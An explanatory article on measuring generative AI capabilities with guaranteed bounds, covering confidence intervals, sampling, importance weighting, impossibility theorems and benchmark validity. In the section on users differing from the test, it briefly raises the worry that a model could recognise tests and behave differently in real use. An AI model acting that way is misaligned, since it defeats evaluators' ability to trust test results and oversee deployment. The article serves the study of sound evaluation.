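# Can the capabilities of generative AI be measured with guaranteed bounds?

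## What it means to guarantee a bound on a capability

A bound on an AI model's capability is a number that the model's true performance on some kind of task does not exceed, or does not fall below. A benchmark, the usual instrument for testing models, gives only a score on a fixed list of questions. People who deploy or regulate models mostly want the bound, since users will ask questions that were never on the list. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), a call for proposals from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, states that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". It sets research teams the target of predicting test values to within 5%. Meeting that target would be useful but would not provide a guarantee, because a method can be accurate on every case someone checks and still be wrong on the next.

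Suppose a company tests a model that turns users' questions into database queries. It gives the model 1,000 questions about its sales database, runs each query, compares the result with an answer key, and counts 870 passes. What can the company claim from this result?

Suppose a model passes 870 of 1,000 test questions, or 87%, on one occasion. If a user's next question comes from the same source as the test questions, the model has roughly an 87% chance of passing it. If the 1,000 were drawn at random from all questions of this kind, a standard calculation gives a lower bound of 85% on the model's pass rate across all of them, with 95% confidence. A guarantee for even the worst question would require the model to pass every question, and its 130 failures rule that out. Even a perfect score on the test would not establish that guarantee, because the model could still fail a question outside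 the test.

### One question, several answers

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again, until it draws a special end marker. As Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues explain in *BEAVER* (2025), the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of passing a question $p$ is then the sum over every answer that would count as correct:

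$$P(\text{pass}\mid p)=\sum_{\text{correct answers}}\ \prod_{i} P(t_i \mid p, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Suppose a user asks how many orders went out in March, and while writing the database query, the model gives probability 0.7 to the shipping-date column and 0.3 to the order-date column. If everything else goes right, the model passes on this question 70% of the time, but a single test run records only a pass (1) or a fail (0).

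Two quite different models can both score 870 out of 1,000. A steady model passes the same 870 questions on every run and fails the other 130. An erratic model passes any question with probability 0.87 on each run. Over five runs of each question, the steady model passes 870 questions all five times. The erratic model passes only about 498 all five times, though it passes nearly every question at least once.

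Real systems lie in between. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents on unfamiliar codebases, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned full credit on all five runs for 15 tasks and at least once for 36. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 earned it on all five runs for 9 tasks and at least once for 47. Which model is more capable depends on whether the user can check several attempts and keep a good one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, three times each. In 30.6% of the 876 model-task pairs, the model succeeded at least once and failed at least once. Two of the models had almost the same success rate (58.9% and 59.4%), but the first passed all three runs on 50.7% of tasks and the second on 42.5%.

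### What the claim is about

A bound on a capability requires a definition of that capability. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) provides one. A *task family* is the full set of tasks that a claim covers. Each task specifies what the model receives and how a *grader* judges its output. The grader can be an answer key, a program, a person or another AI model. A *capability* is a summary of the model's graded results over the whole family, such as its average success rate or the share of questions it would pass five times out of five.

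Their standard for a good evaluation has two parts, a margin $\varepsilon$ and an error rate $\delta$. If $C$ is the true capability and $\hat C$ the estimate, the procedure must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(|\hat C - C| \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

for every model in the class under consideration. The words "for every model" matter most here. When testers draw tasks at random from one fixed distribution and want the average, the class can include any model whatsoever: as Wu and colleagues point out, the guarantee rests on the random draw alone. It would hold equally well for a lookup table.

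Claims also differ in direction. A lower bound supports "the model can do at least this much", which is what a buyer wants to hear. An upper bound supports "the model can do no more than this", which matters to someone deciding whether a model needs safeguards. The 870 passes yield both, a lower bound of about 85% and an upper bound of about 89%, each at 95% confidence. But the two do not travel equally well. A better prompt might lift the model to 93%, and the lower bound would survive while the upper bound would turn out to describe one set-up only. An upper bound on what a model *can* do needs evidence about elicitation, the effort spent on getting its best performance. (A ceiling on the failure rate is a lower bound on success in other words: "fails at most 15%" and "passes at least 85%" are one claim.)

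A guarantee must also specify whether it covers the average or the worst case. Suppose 80% of the company's questions come from the sales team and the model passes 95% of those, while the other 20% come from finance and it passes 55%. The average is 87%, but the model fails nearly half of the finance team's questions. Failures on individual questions can be even harder to detect. If the family holds a million equally likely questions and the model always fails on exactly 100 of them, a random test of 1,000 will miss all 100 about nine times in ten. Missing them hardly affects an estimate of the average, since the true pass rate is 99.99%, but a claim that the model passes every question would be false. Testers with black-box access see only the model's answers to the inputs they send, so without assumptions about what function the model computes, they can't rule out errors on inputs they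 didn't test.

### Three grades of assurance

Statements about a capability that go beyond the plain score come in three grades. The table applies each to the query-writing model. The 70% and the range from 0.81 to 0.93 are invented.

| | What the company could say | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | The model passed 870 of these 1,000 questions on this run. | The grader marked some answers wrongly. |
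| Model-based estimate | On questions that need five tables, it will pass 70%, give or take 6 points. | The assumed link between difficulty and success breaks down at five tables. |
| Confidence bound | With 95% confidence, it passes at least 85% of the questions staff ask. | The draw was unlucky, or it was not a random draw from what staff ask, or the grader erred. |
| Sound bound | On this one question, the probability of a passing answer lies between 0.81 and 0.93. | The grader accepts wrong queries, or the model in use differs from the one in the calculation. |

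A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that gives a true bound at least 95% of the time. If many companies follow the procedure correctly, at most about one in twenty will get a false bound, and those companies won't be able to tell that theirs is false.

A sound bound can't fail because of an unlucky sample, since it doesn't rely on sampling. In the method of Wadhwa and colleagues, a program works through the model's most likely answers and adds up their exact probabilities. If the correct answers found so far have a total probability of 0.81 and the wrong ones 0.07, the remaining 0.12 could be correct or wrong, so the probability of a correct answer is between 0.81 and 0.93. More computation can only narrow this range. The method needs the model's output probabilities, and its bounds are guaranteed only relative to the grader that judges the answers. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge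 that a property such as harmfulness has no complete formal specification, so any proof about it actually concerns a proxy that a program can check.

The sound bound in the table covers only one question, while the confidence bound covers the whole family but has a 5% risk of being wrong, so the table does not rank them. When Wadhwa and colleagues make a claim about a whole distribution of prompts, they return to sampling and attach a confidence level.

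### Why open-ended answers are hard to sample

Users can word their queries however they like, so the number of possible queries is, for practical purposes, unlimited. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{150}$ strings of 30 tokens. Nobody can check them all, but a random sample of 1,000 queries supports the same statement about an average whether it is drawn from a million queries or infinitely many.

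Drawing questions at random requires a distribution, a rule for how often each question comes up. Nobody has an agreed one for "questions about a database", let alone for "mathematical reasoning". The average depends on which distribution is used. In the example above, if the finance team's share of questions grows from a fifth to a half, the average drops from 87% to 75%, even though the model and its answers stay the same.

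Most benchmark builders do not choose their questions at random. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1% used random sampling, and 7.0% used nothing else; 12.3% just used whatever dataset was available. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The paper illustrates the sampling problem with an exam that students take without calculators. The exam's writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict its performance on larger numbers. Most published benchmarks therefore lack the random sampling that is the main premise of a confidence bound on anything beyond the listed questions.

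The other difficulty is that someone has to decide which answers are correct. Strictly, the company's 870 counts agreements with its answer key, and the key can be wrong even for database queries, which a computer can run to compare results. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) audited two widely used benchmarks of this task and found errors in 52.8% of the examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and 62.8% of those in Spider 2.0-Snow. One question asks about enrolment in grades 1 through 12, but the reference query uses a column that also counts kindergarten, so a model that reads the question correctly can be marked wrong. Other questions allow several readings, and the key accepts only one. When the team corrected 100 examples and re-ran 16 systems, one system's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to first.

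### A score as evidence of a capability

Social scientists have long measured things that can't be observed directly, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of problem. The group, led from Microsoft Research, had already proposed a standard form for every measurement task in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024): measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. Evaluators must define each of these four terms precisely, turn the definitions into a procedure, and apply it, and an evaluation can go wrong at any of these steps.

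The concept, amount, instance and population are hard to define for the query-writing model. The concept is a correct query, but it is unclear whether a query counts as correct if it omits a filter that makes no difference to today's data. The amount could be the pass rate on one attempt or on five in a row. An instance might be a question alone or a question with the conversation before it. The population might be the questions staff ask in an ordinary quarter, in which case a test set full of deliberately tricky questions will give the wrong number. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't specify how to carry out the measurement or what decision the result should inform.

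*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) draws a related distinction between what an instrument indicates (870) and the outcome of a measurement (a capability inferred from the 870). A statistical model links the two. A single scale of capability may not exist. If one model is better at joining tables and another at handling dates, we can't say which is more capable until we decide how much each skill counts.

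Researchers can test empirically whether a benchmark's score tracks the capability it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that benchmarks of the same capability should agree more with one another than with benchmarks of other capabilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a check of this kind on 56 benchmarks with 53 models. Some benchmarks ranked the models more like benchmarks of a different concept than like those of their own. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a format agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. A narrow interval around a score from such a benchmark would precisely bound something other than the capability it is named for.

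The most general version of the point comes from Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*. They hold that a score is evidence of capability only under a theory of what capability is and how it shows up in a test. Most evaluators adopt classical test theory without noticing: an observed score is a true score plus an error that averages out to zero. For language models they think this is wrong, because wording shifts results systematically. On question $i$ with wording $x_i$, the score is

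$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + \epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true success rate, $s(x_i)$ the effect of the wording and $\epsilon_i$ random error. If one team writes the whole benchmark in one style, the wording effects need not cancel, and the data cannot separate them from the true rate: add any constant to $\theta_i$, subtract it from $s$, and the scores look the same.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks. In 38 of the 56 combinations, accuracy on the original wording differed systematically from the average over rewordings, by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the 15-point figure is a poor guide to today's largest systems, and according to their analysis the problem shrinks as models grow less sensitive to wording. They still found it in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. On its public page for *Artificial Intelligence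 Quantified*, DARPA says it wants mathematics partly because a model may answer a simple rewording of a quiz question differently.

The choice of theory also changes what the same answers mean. In a later version of their paper, Jo and Wilson fitted four theories to one set of results. Under a theory that weighs questions by difficulty, one model was rated less able on one task than on another despite equal accuracy on both, because the questions in the first were easier. Under a theory of separate skills, poor results on recommending films were attributed to weak social reasoning. When they added world knowledge as a separate skill, it accounted for part of the poor results, and the social-reasoning scores rose. In the database example, suppose all 130 failures involve joining four or more tables. The results could be read as "87% success" or as "cannot do large joins", and the two readings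 give very different forecasts for a quarter in which staff ask for more large joins.

For someone tuning a model, a benchmark is a quick way to compare versions, and it seems to need no theory if it tracks later performance, as engineers argue in a reply that Jo and Wilson discuss. Someone who issues a bound does need a theory, because they have to say what quantity the number bounds, but the theory can be very simple. If the company defines the capability as the average pass rate over the questions its staff ask in a quarter, and tests the model on a random sample of those questions, the guarantee that Wu and colleagues describe doesn't require a difficulty scale or a hidden skill. The guarantee then covers only that mix of questions, not how good the model is at writing queries in general.

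## Which capability claims a finite set of tests can certify

The company in the example can bound its model's average pass rate on the questions staff ask in a quarter. It will probably want to claim more, such as that the model does well in every department or never gets a certain kind of query wrong. Wu and colleagues work out which such claims a finite number of tests can support, using the standard given above with margin $\varepsilon$ and error rate $\delta$. If the capability is a list of numbers, such as one pass rate per department, every number must be within $\varepsilon$ of its true value at the same time.

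Wu and colleagues assume a tester with black-box access who can choose each question based on earlier answers and can ask questions from outside the task family. So when they prove that no such tester can certify a claim, choosing the questions more cleverly won't make it certifiable.

### One known source of questions

A random sample of questions is enough to certify a model's average performance over one known distribution, whatever the model. Sampling is like drawing slips from a pile that holds one slip for each time a member of staff might ask a question, already marked "pass" or "fail" according to what the model would do. The number of questions needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the margin of error, so halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

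The argument fails if someone can change the marks after the draw, and training on the test questions does that. Suppose the 1,000 test questions leaked into the training data of two models. Both score 1,000 out of 1,000, but one learned to write queries, while the other memorised the answers and fails on everything else. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves that an evaluator who sees only the answers to a possibly leaked test can estimate the true average if, and essentially only if, a small number of inputs account for nearly all use.

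Talwar's example of such concentrated use is a transit agency's chatbot. "How much is a monthly pass?" belongs in the test even if the model saw it many times in training, because users will ask it. Word use is concentrated too. In a large collection of Reddit posts, 10,000 distinct words make up nearly 93% of all word occurrences, so a leaked list of common words could still be a fair test of a text-to-speech system. Staff word their database questions freely, so the company can't count on the same questions recurring and needs test questions that the developer could not have trained on.

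### Many departments at once

Suppose the company has twelve departments and wants a pass rate for each. If a margin of 3 points takes about 1,000 questions for one department, twelve unrelated departments take about 12,000, plus some extra so that all twelve estimates are right at the same time. Wu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, because the number of tests for $m$ unrelated settings and a margin of $\varepsilon$ must grow at least in proportion to $m/\varepsilon^2$.

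The proof uses a model whose behaviour in each setting is independent of its behaviour in the others. Each setting contains a single question, and a separate coin flip decides whether the model fails on it slightly more than half the time ($\tfrac12+2\varepsilon$) or slightly less ($\tfrac12-2\varepsilon$). Telling these rates apart takes a number of runs proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. If the tester has far fewer than $m/\varepsilon^2$ runs in total for $m$ settings, at least one setting gets too few. Asking only for the pass rate of the worst setting doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, since any setting could be the worst.

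Real departments do have things in common. Suppose marketing and logistics both ask two kinds of question, those that need one table and those that need several, but in different proportions. Suppose also that within each kind the two departments ask the same questions equally often. The company can then run one shared test, half of each kind, and reweight the results:

| | One table | Several tables |
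|---|---|---|
| Share of marketing's questions | 80% | 20% |
| Share of logistics' questions | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the shared test | 50% | 50% |
| Weight when estimating for marketing | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight when estimating for logistics | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Passes in a test of 1,000 | 475 of 500 | 300 of 500 |

Each weight is a question type's share of the department's questions divided by its share of the test, so types that are underrepresented in the test count for more. For marketing the estimate is $(1.6\times475+0.4\times300)/1000$, or 88%. For logistics it is $(0.4\times475+1.6\times300)/1000$, or 67%. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Every answer is used in both estimates, and the method requires no assumptions about the model.

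The price is some loss of precision, because a handful of lucky passes among heavily weighted questions can shift the result. Wu and colleagues measure this loss with the $\chi^2$ divergence (chi-squared) between a department's distribution of questions $p$ and the test's distribution $q$:

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_z q(z)\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}-1\right)^2$$

The sum runs over the possible questions $z$. For marketing, the weights differ from 1 by 0.6 on both halves of the test, so the divergence is $0.6^2 = 0.36$, and logistics has the same value. The *χ²-radius* of a family of settings $p_1,\dots,p_m$ is the largest divergence that remains after choosing the best possible test:

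$$V=\inf_q\ \max_i\ \chi^2(p_i\,\|\,q)$$

In this example the half-and-half test is the best choice, so $V=0.36$. Up to a constant factor, a shared sample of size

$$n=\frac{(1+V)\,\log(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough to estimate all $m$ averages. With the two halves fixed at equal size, about 1,360 shared questions estimate both departments' averages as precisely as 1,000 questions drawn separately from each, even in the least favourable case. The procedure that Wu and colleagues analyse draws its questions at random from $q$, averages the weighted results in blocks and takes the median of the block averages, which stops a few heavily weighted questions from swinging the result.

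The shared test saves a modest amount for two departments and much more for many. A department that asks only one-table questions would have weights of 2 and 0, and a divergence of 1. No mix of the two kinds can be further from the shared test than that, so $1+V$ never exceeds 2, however many departments the company has. The logarithm of $m$ stays in the formula, and Wu and colleagues show that some families need it even when $V$ is at most 1. If $m$ departments share no questions, the best test gives each an equal part, $1+V$ equals $m$, and the shared test saves nothing over separate tests.

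The approach also extends to infinitely many settings. Wu and colleagues replace the infinite family with a finite list that includes a close match for every setting, and test for the settings on that list. For example, the company might not know in what proportion next year's departments will ask the two kinds of question. It can test for 26 mixes, with 0%, 4%, 8% and so on up to 100% one-table questions. Any proportion is within 2 percentage points of one of these mixes, and a 2-point change in the mix can change the average pass rate by at most 2 points.

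A large χ²-radius doesn't always mean that evaluation needs many test questions. Suppose 0.1% of one department's questions come from a part of the database that the test samples with a probability of one in a billion. The divergence is then at least 250, yet those questions can move the department's average by at most 0.1 points, so the tester could ignore them. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of test questions must grow with the χ²-radius only under a condition that excludes such extreme weights. They leave open what the right measure is without that condition.

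### When users differ from the test

Weighting works when the tester knows how the real questions differ from the test questions. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies the case where the tester doesn't know this. In one example, a self-driving car is tested on drives with very little snow, then used where it snows on nearly every trip. In another, a language model is tested on mostly polite text, then used by people who write mostly in toxic language.

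Suppose one in 10,000 test questions for the query-writing model is in French, and the company opens an office where half the questions are in French. A random test of 1,000 questions has about a 90% chance of containing none in French. In that case, a model that passes every question and one that fails only the French questions get identical results, but at the new office the first fails on 0% of questions and the second on 50%. Any estimate of the new office's failure rate based on those results must be off by at least 25 percentage points for one of the two models.

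Srivastava's theorem covers any number of random tests $k$. If the troublesome inputs have share $r$ in the test source and share $s$ in real use, and the failure rate is higher on them by $L$, then for some model the error averages at least

$$\frac{sL}{4}\,(1-r)^k$$

That comes to 11 percentage points for the French example. The company would need about 30,000 random questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one French question. Importance weighting of the original test wouldn't help much, since each French question would have a weight of 5,000.

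The company can easily fix this by writing 500 French questions, but only if someone thinks to test French. Srivastava assumes that the tester has no access to the distribution in real use, and that the two models being compared differ completely on the troublesome inputs and not at all elsewhere. Under those assumptions, the tester can't learn which feature matters. A tester who can see even a small sample of real traffic is better off than the one in the theorem. Srivastava worries most about a model that uses such a feature to recognise tests and behaves differently in real use, because then the gap between testing and use isn't an accident of sampling.

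### "Correct on every input"

A claim about average accuracy can hold even if the model fails on a few inputs, whichever inputs they are, but a single failure disproves a claim such as "the model adds any two 33-bit integers correctly". A 33-bit integer is a whole number between 0 and about 8.6 billion. Writing down a pair takes $n=66$ bits, so there are $2^{66}$ possible inputs, about 74 billion billion.

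Wu and colleagues study this kind of claim with Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that turn a string of bits into a single bit. Here the output is 1 if the model fails on that input and 0 if it passes. The tester may run $T$ tests and has to estimate the total number of failing inputs to within $M$, succeeding at least two times in three whatever the circuit. They prove that this is impossible whenever

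$$T\,(2M+1)\le 2^{\,n-2}$$

The proof hides a block of failures among the inputs:

1. Take two models. The first never fails. The second fails on a block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs that starts at a random place, and passes everywhere else.
2. Fix the tester's strategy. Against the first model every answer is a pass, so the strategy always produces the same list of at most $T$ inputs.
3. The chance that the random block covers anything on this list is about $T(2M+1)/2^n$ at most, which the condition keeps to a quarter. So about three times in four, the second model passes every test too, and the tester sees exactly the same results from both.
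4. The tester now has to report a number. If it is $M$ or less, it is wrong by more than $M$ for the second model, which has $2M+1$ failures. If it is more than $M$, it is wrong by more than $M$ for the first model, which has none.
5. Let a coin flip decide which model the tester faces. When the results are all passes, the tester's number is wrong at least half the time, so the overall chance of error is about 3/8, more than the one in three allowed. Choosing questions at random doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is a mixture of fixed ones.

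With a billion tests of 33-bit addition, $2M+1$ can be as large as 18.4 billion, so the tests can't determine the number of failing pairs to within about 9.2 billion. A model that got every sum wrong for two neighbouring values of the first number would fail on roughly 18.4 billion pairs.

For someone who cares about the average failure rate, 18.4 billion failures matter little because they amount to one input in four billion. If the model passed a billion randomly chosen pairs, the tester could claim with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3 pairs in a billion, but couldn't claim that it never fails.

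A billion passing answers can fail to locate the block, even though 66 bits are enough to specify where it starts. Each pass rules out only the starting points that would have put the block over that input.

### How far the impossibility reaches

The theorem is about circuits, and nobody has proved it for trained language models. The circuit it needs is very simple and only checks whether the input lies within the block, endpoints included. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks, including transformers, the design behind most language models. That seems likely for the set of all networks that someone could build, but less clear for the networks that training actually produces, which might rarely contain an isolated block of errors in an otherwise unremarkable place.

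A guarantee has to hold even if an adversary puts the errors where the tester has no reason to look. A model that learned arithmetic from examples may instead fail on recognisable types of input, such as sums with many carries, and a tester who suspects this can test those inputs directly. That is a good way to find failures, but finding none doesn't prove there are none, because the tester may be wrong about where errors lie. Knowing the shape of the errors can also help less than expected. Even if the tester knew that failures always come in blocks of 18.4 billion inputs, catching every such block would take about four billion evenly spaced tests, and those tests could still miss shorter blocks.

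Passing a finite set of tests can support a claim about every input if the tester has much stronger knowledge about the model. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions. A parity function returns 1 if an odd number of certain bits in its input are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if the tester knows that the model computes some parity function, a wrong one has only about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests, and passing them supports the claim that the model is correct on every input.

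In some cases the structure of the task is enough, with no assumption about how the model works. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, explains a method by Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld that does this for multiplication. To multiply $x$ by $y$, split each number at random into two parts, ask the program for the four products of the parts, and add them up:

$$xy = x_1y_1+x_1y_2+x_2y_1+x_2y_2$$

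The full method includes a simple correction for when the random parts add up to more than the largest allowed number. Each of the four requests multiplies two random numbers, even if $x$ and $y$ are not random. If the program is wrong on at most 1/16 of all inputs, all four answers are right with probability at least 3/4. Users can make an error as unlikely as they wish by repeating this with new random splits and taking the most common total. About 166 rounds bring the probability of error below one in a million for any given pair.

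So a claim about an average, which sampling can support, becomes a claim about every input. A hidden block of 18 billion failures would make no difference, since random requests almost never land in it. But the guarantee applies to the model together with the splitting procedure, so the model may still be wrong when asked directly for $x$ times $y$. The MIT lecture notes *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* describe the same conversion from "most inputs" to "all inputs" as possible for certain classes of function.

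Talwar uses this idea to handle leaked test questions. The model may have memorised the answer to a leaked question, so the evaluator instead reconstructs an answer from the model's responses to fresh random inputs and compares it with the answer key. The evaluator then measures how often the model's direct answers to fresh questions match the reconstructed ones, which requires no answer key. For parity functions, the two checks together bound the model's true error rate, and the bound is looser the further the model is from computing any parity function.

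Database queries have some structure of this kind. The orders for a quarter should equal the sum of the orders for its three months, so the company can check the model's answers against one another. But it has no way to break any given question into random, typical ones whose answers determine the original answer, so these checks can reveal errors but can't rule them out.

### Wording a claim so that tests can support it

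Wu and colleagues advise evaluators to state the assumptions about the task family on which a guarantee depends. For the shared test of marketing and logistics, the company could write:

> We are 95% confident that this version of the model, with this prompt and answer key, passes at least 86% of marketing's questions and at least 63% of logistics' questions. The 95% applies to both figures jointly. We assume that each department keeps its present mix of one-table and several-table questions, that within each kind the two departments ask the same questions equally often, and that we drew the test questions at random from those they ask. The developer had no access to the test questions.

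The claim could fail if any part of this statement were removed. The company can reweight the old results if logistics starts asking more questions that involve several tables, but it needs new tests if the new office starts asking questions in French.

If the pass mark is 85%, only an enormous test can reliably separate a model with a true pass rate of 85.0% from one with 84.9%. Warmbrand describes the standard solution, which is to set two thresholds with a gap between them. The company might promise to approve nearly every model with a true pass rate of at least 88% and to reject nearly every model with a rate of 82% or lower, but promise nothing about those in between. A narrower gap requires more tests.

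A claim that uses a word like "never" or "any" needs to state a rate instead, unless the tester can point to structure like that of multiplication. For example, "the model never writes a query that deletes data" is a claim about every question, so 1,000 clean results can't certify it. They do support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the model writes such a query for fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of the questions staff ask. If that rate is still too high, the company can give the model a database account without permission to delete anything, so the guarantee no longer depends on what the model writes.

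## Computing a bound from sampled answers

The bounds given so far for the query-writing model, such as "passes at least 85%" and "fails on fewer than about 3 in 1,000", come from short calculations on randomly drawn questions. The arithmetic takes a line of code. Most of the work goes into making sure that the arithmetic applies:

1. State the claim: the model version, its prompt and settings, the grader and the distribution of questions.
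2. Fix the number of questions, the confidence level and the formula.
3. Draw the questions independently from that distribution.
4. Put each question to the model in a fresh session and grade the answer as a pass or a fail.
5. Compute the bound from the number of passes.

The company could draw its sample by numbering every question in last quarter's log and picking 1,000 with a random number generator. The bound then applies to last quarter's mix of questions.

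The claim also has to include rules for scoring awkward cases, and the tester has to set them before testing starts. Suppose the database cuts off 30 of the 1,000 queries because they run too long. If the tester drops them, the score becomes 870 of 970, or 89.7%, and describes only the questions whose queries finish in time. If the tester counts them as fails, the score still describes all questions.

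### Hoeffding's inequality and the Clopper-Pearson interval

Let $p$ be the true pass rate and $\hat p$ the share of passes among $n$ independently drawn questions. Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how often the two are far apart:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

To get a margin of $\varepsilon$ with an error rate of $\delta$, set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solve for $n$:

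$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 3 points at 95% confidence requires $3.69/0.0018$, or about 2,050 questions. With 1,000 questions, the margin at the same confidence is 4.3 points, so 870 passes would imply a true pass rate between 82.7% and 91.3%.

To prove the bound, take any $\lambda>0$. The sample rate overshoots the true rate by at least $\varepsilon$ exactly when $e^{\lambda n(\hat p-p)}$ is at least $e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}$. A non-negative quantity reaches a level $t>0$ with probability at most its average divided by $t$. Because the questions are independent, the average of this exponential is a product of $n$ factors, one per question. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8}$ because scores lie between 0 and 1. The probability of the overshoot is therefore at most $e^{n\lambda^2/8-\lambda n\varepsilon}$. Choosing $\lambda=4\varepsilon$ minimizes this limit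 and gives $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The same limit holds for an undershoot, so the bound on both together has a factor of 2. If the questions are related, the average no longer splits into a product and the proof fails.

Hoeffding's inequality also works for partial credit, since it requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1. Its margin is wide because the formula allows for the most variable case, in which half the answers pass, and results near 87% vary less than that.

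For plain passes and fails, the Clopper-Pearson interval of 1934 does better because it uses the exact binomial probabilities. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, define its ends $p_L$ and $p_U$, after $x$ passes in $n$ trials, by two equations:

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

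With $\alpha=0.05$ and 870 passes, the lower end is 84.8%. If that were the true pass rate, a sample would contain 870 or more passes only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is 89.0%, where 870 or fewer passes would be equally rare. A company that wants only a lower bound can put the whole 5% on that side, which raises the bound to 85.1%, but it has to choose this before seeing the results.

Standard software can solve these equations. It computes the lower end as a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters $x$ and $n-x+1$. Bayesian statistics often uses beta distributions to express assumptions about which values are likely before seeing the data, but *RubricWorld* (2026), a paper on improving the rubrics of AI graders, points out that the beta quantile here is only a way to compute the bound.

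The Clopper-Pearson method needs the most questions when the pass rate is near 50%. Even then, it needs about 1,100 for a margin of 3 points, roughly half as many as Hoeffding's formula requires.

### When no answer fails

Suppose the model answers $n$ questions and never writes a query that deletes data. If its true rate of doing so is $q$, a clean run of that length has probability $(1-q)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

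$$q=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. It takes 59 answers without a failure to bound the failure rate below 5%, 299 for 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. A single failure among 1,000 answers raises the bound from 0.30% to 0.47%.

Nazeri and colleagues put $\alpha/2$ where the formula above has 0.05, because they build a two-sided interval. The result is about $3.7/n$ at 95% confidence. Both rules are correct, theirs for a two-sided interval and the one above for a one-sided bound.

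*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses the rule on small samples to certify policies for when a model should decline to answer. For one policy on Google's Gemma 2 2B, 41 cases without a failure of one kind gave an upper bound of 7%, and 22 cases without a failure of another kind gave 13%. The limits were 15% and 50%, so the policy passed. Of two other policies held to the same 50% limit, one passed with 6 failures in 22 cases, a bound of 47%, and the other did not pass with 8 in 22, a bound of 56%, so certification from a sample this small can depend on a couple of answers.

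A sample with no failures cannot give a positive lower bound on the failure rate, however large the sample is. Nazeri and colleagues had this problem when they sampled a model's answers to one prompt and saw no harmful ones. Rates that small require the rare-event methods described later.

### Questions that belong together

Suppose the company draws 50 report topics at random and writes 20 questions on each. It has 1,000 graded answers again, but two questions on the same topic often need the same awkward table, so they tend to pass or fail together. With $m$ questions in each group and a correlation $\rho$ between results in the same group, the variance of the average grows by a factor called the design effect:

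$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+19\times 0.2 = 4.8$$

The 1,000 questions carry about as much information as $1000/4.8$, or 208, independent ones, so the margin around 87% grows from about 2.1 percentage points to 4.6.

A tester can see correlation within topics in the spread of the topics' pass rates. If all 1,000 questions were independent, the pass rates of the 50 topics would scatter around 87% with a standard deviation of about 7.5 points. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is about 16.5 points, and many topics have perfect scores while some have very poor ones.

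The correlation doesn't have to be guessed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide from Anthropic to the statistics of model testing, recommends a clustered standard error. (A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.) It starts from the ordinary one and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2=SE^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\ne i}(s_{i,c}-\bar s)(s_{j,c}-\bar s)$$

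Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $c$ and $\bar s$ is the overall average. A pair adds to the variance when both scores are on the same side of the average and subtracts from it when they are on opposite sides. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares this sum with a statistical model that assumes the same correlation in every group. The two agree when the groups are alike. When scores are more strongly correlated in some groups than in others, Miller's sum still estimates the right quantity, while the single correlation is an approximation.

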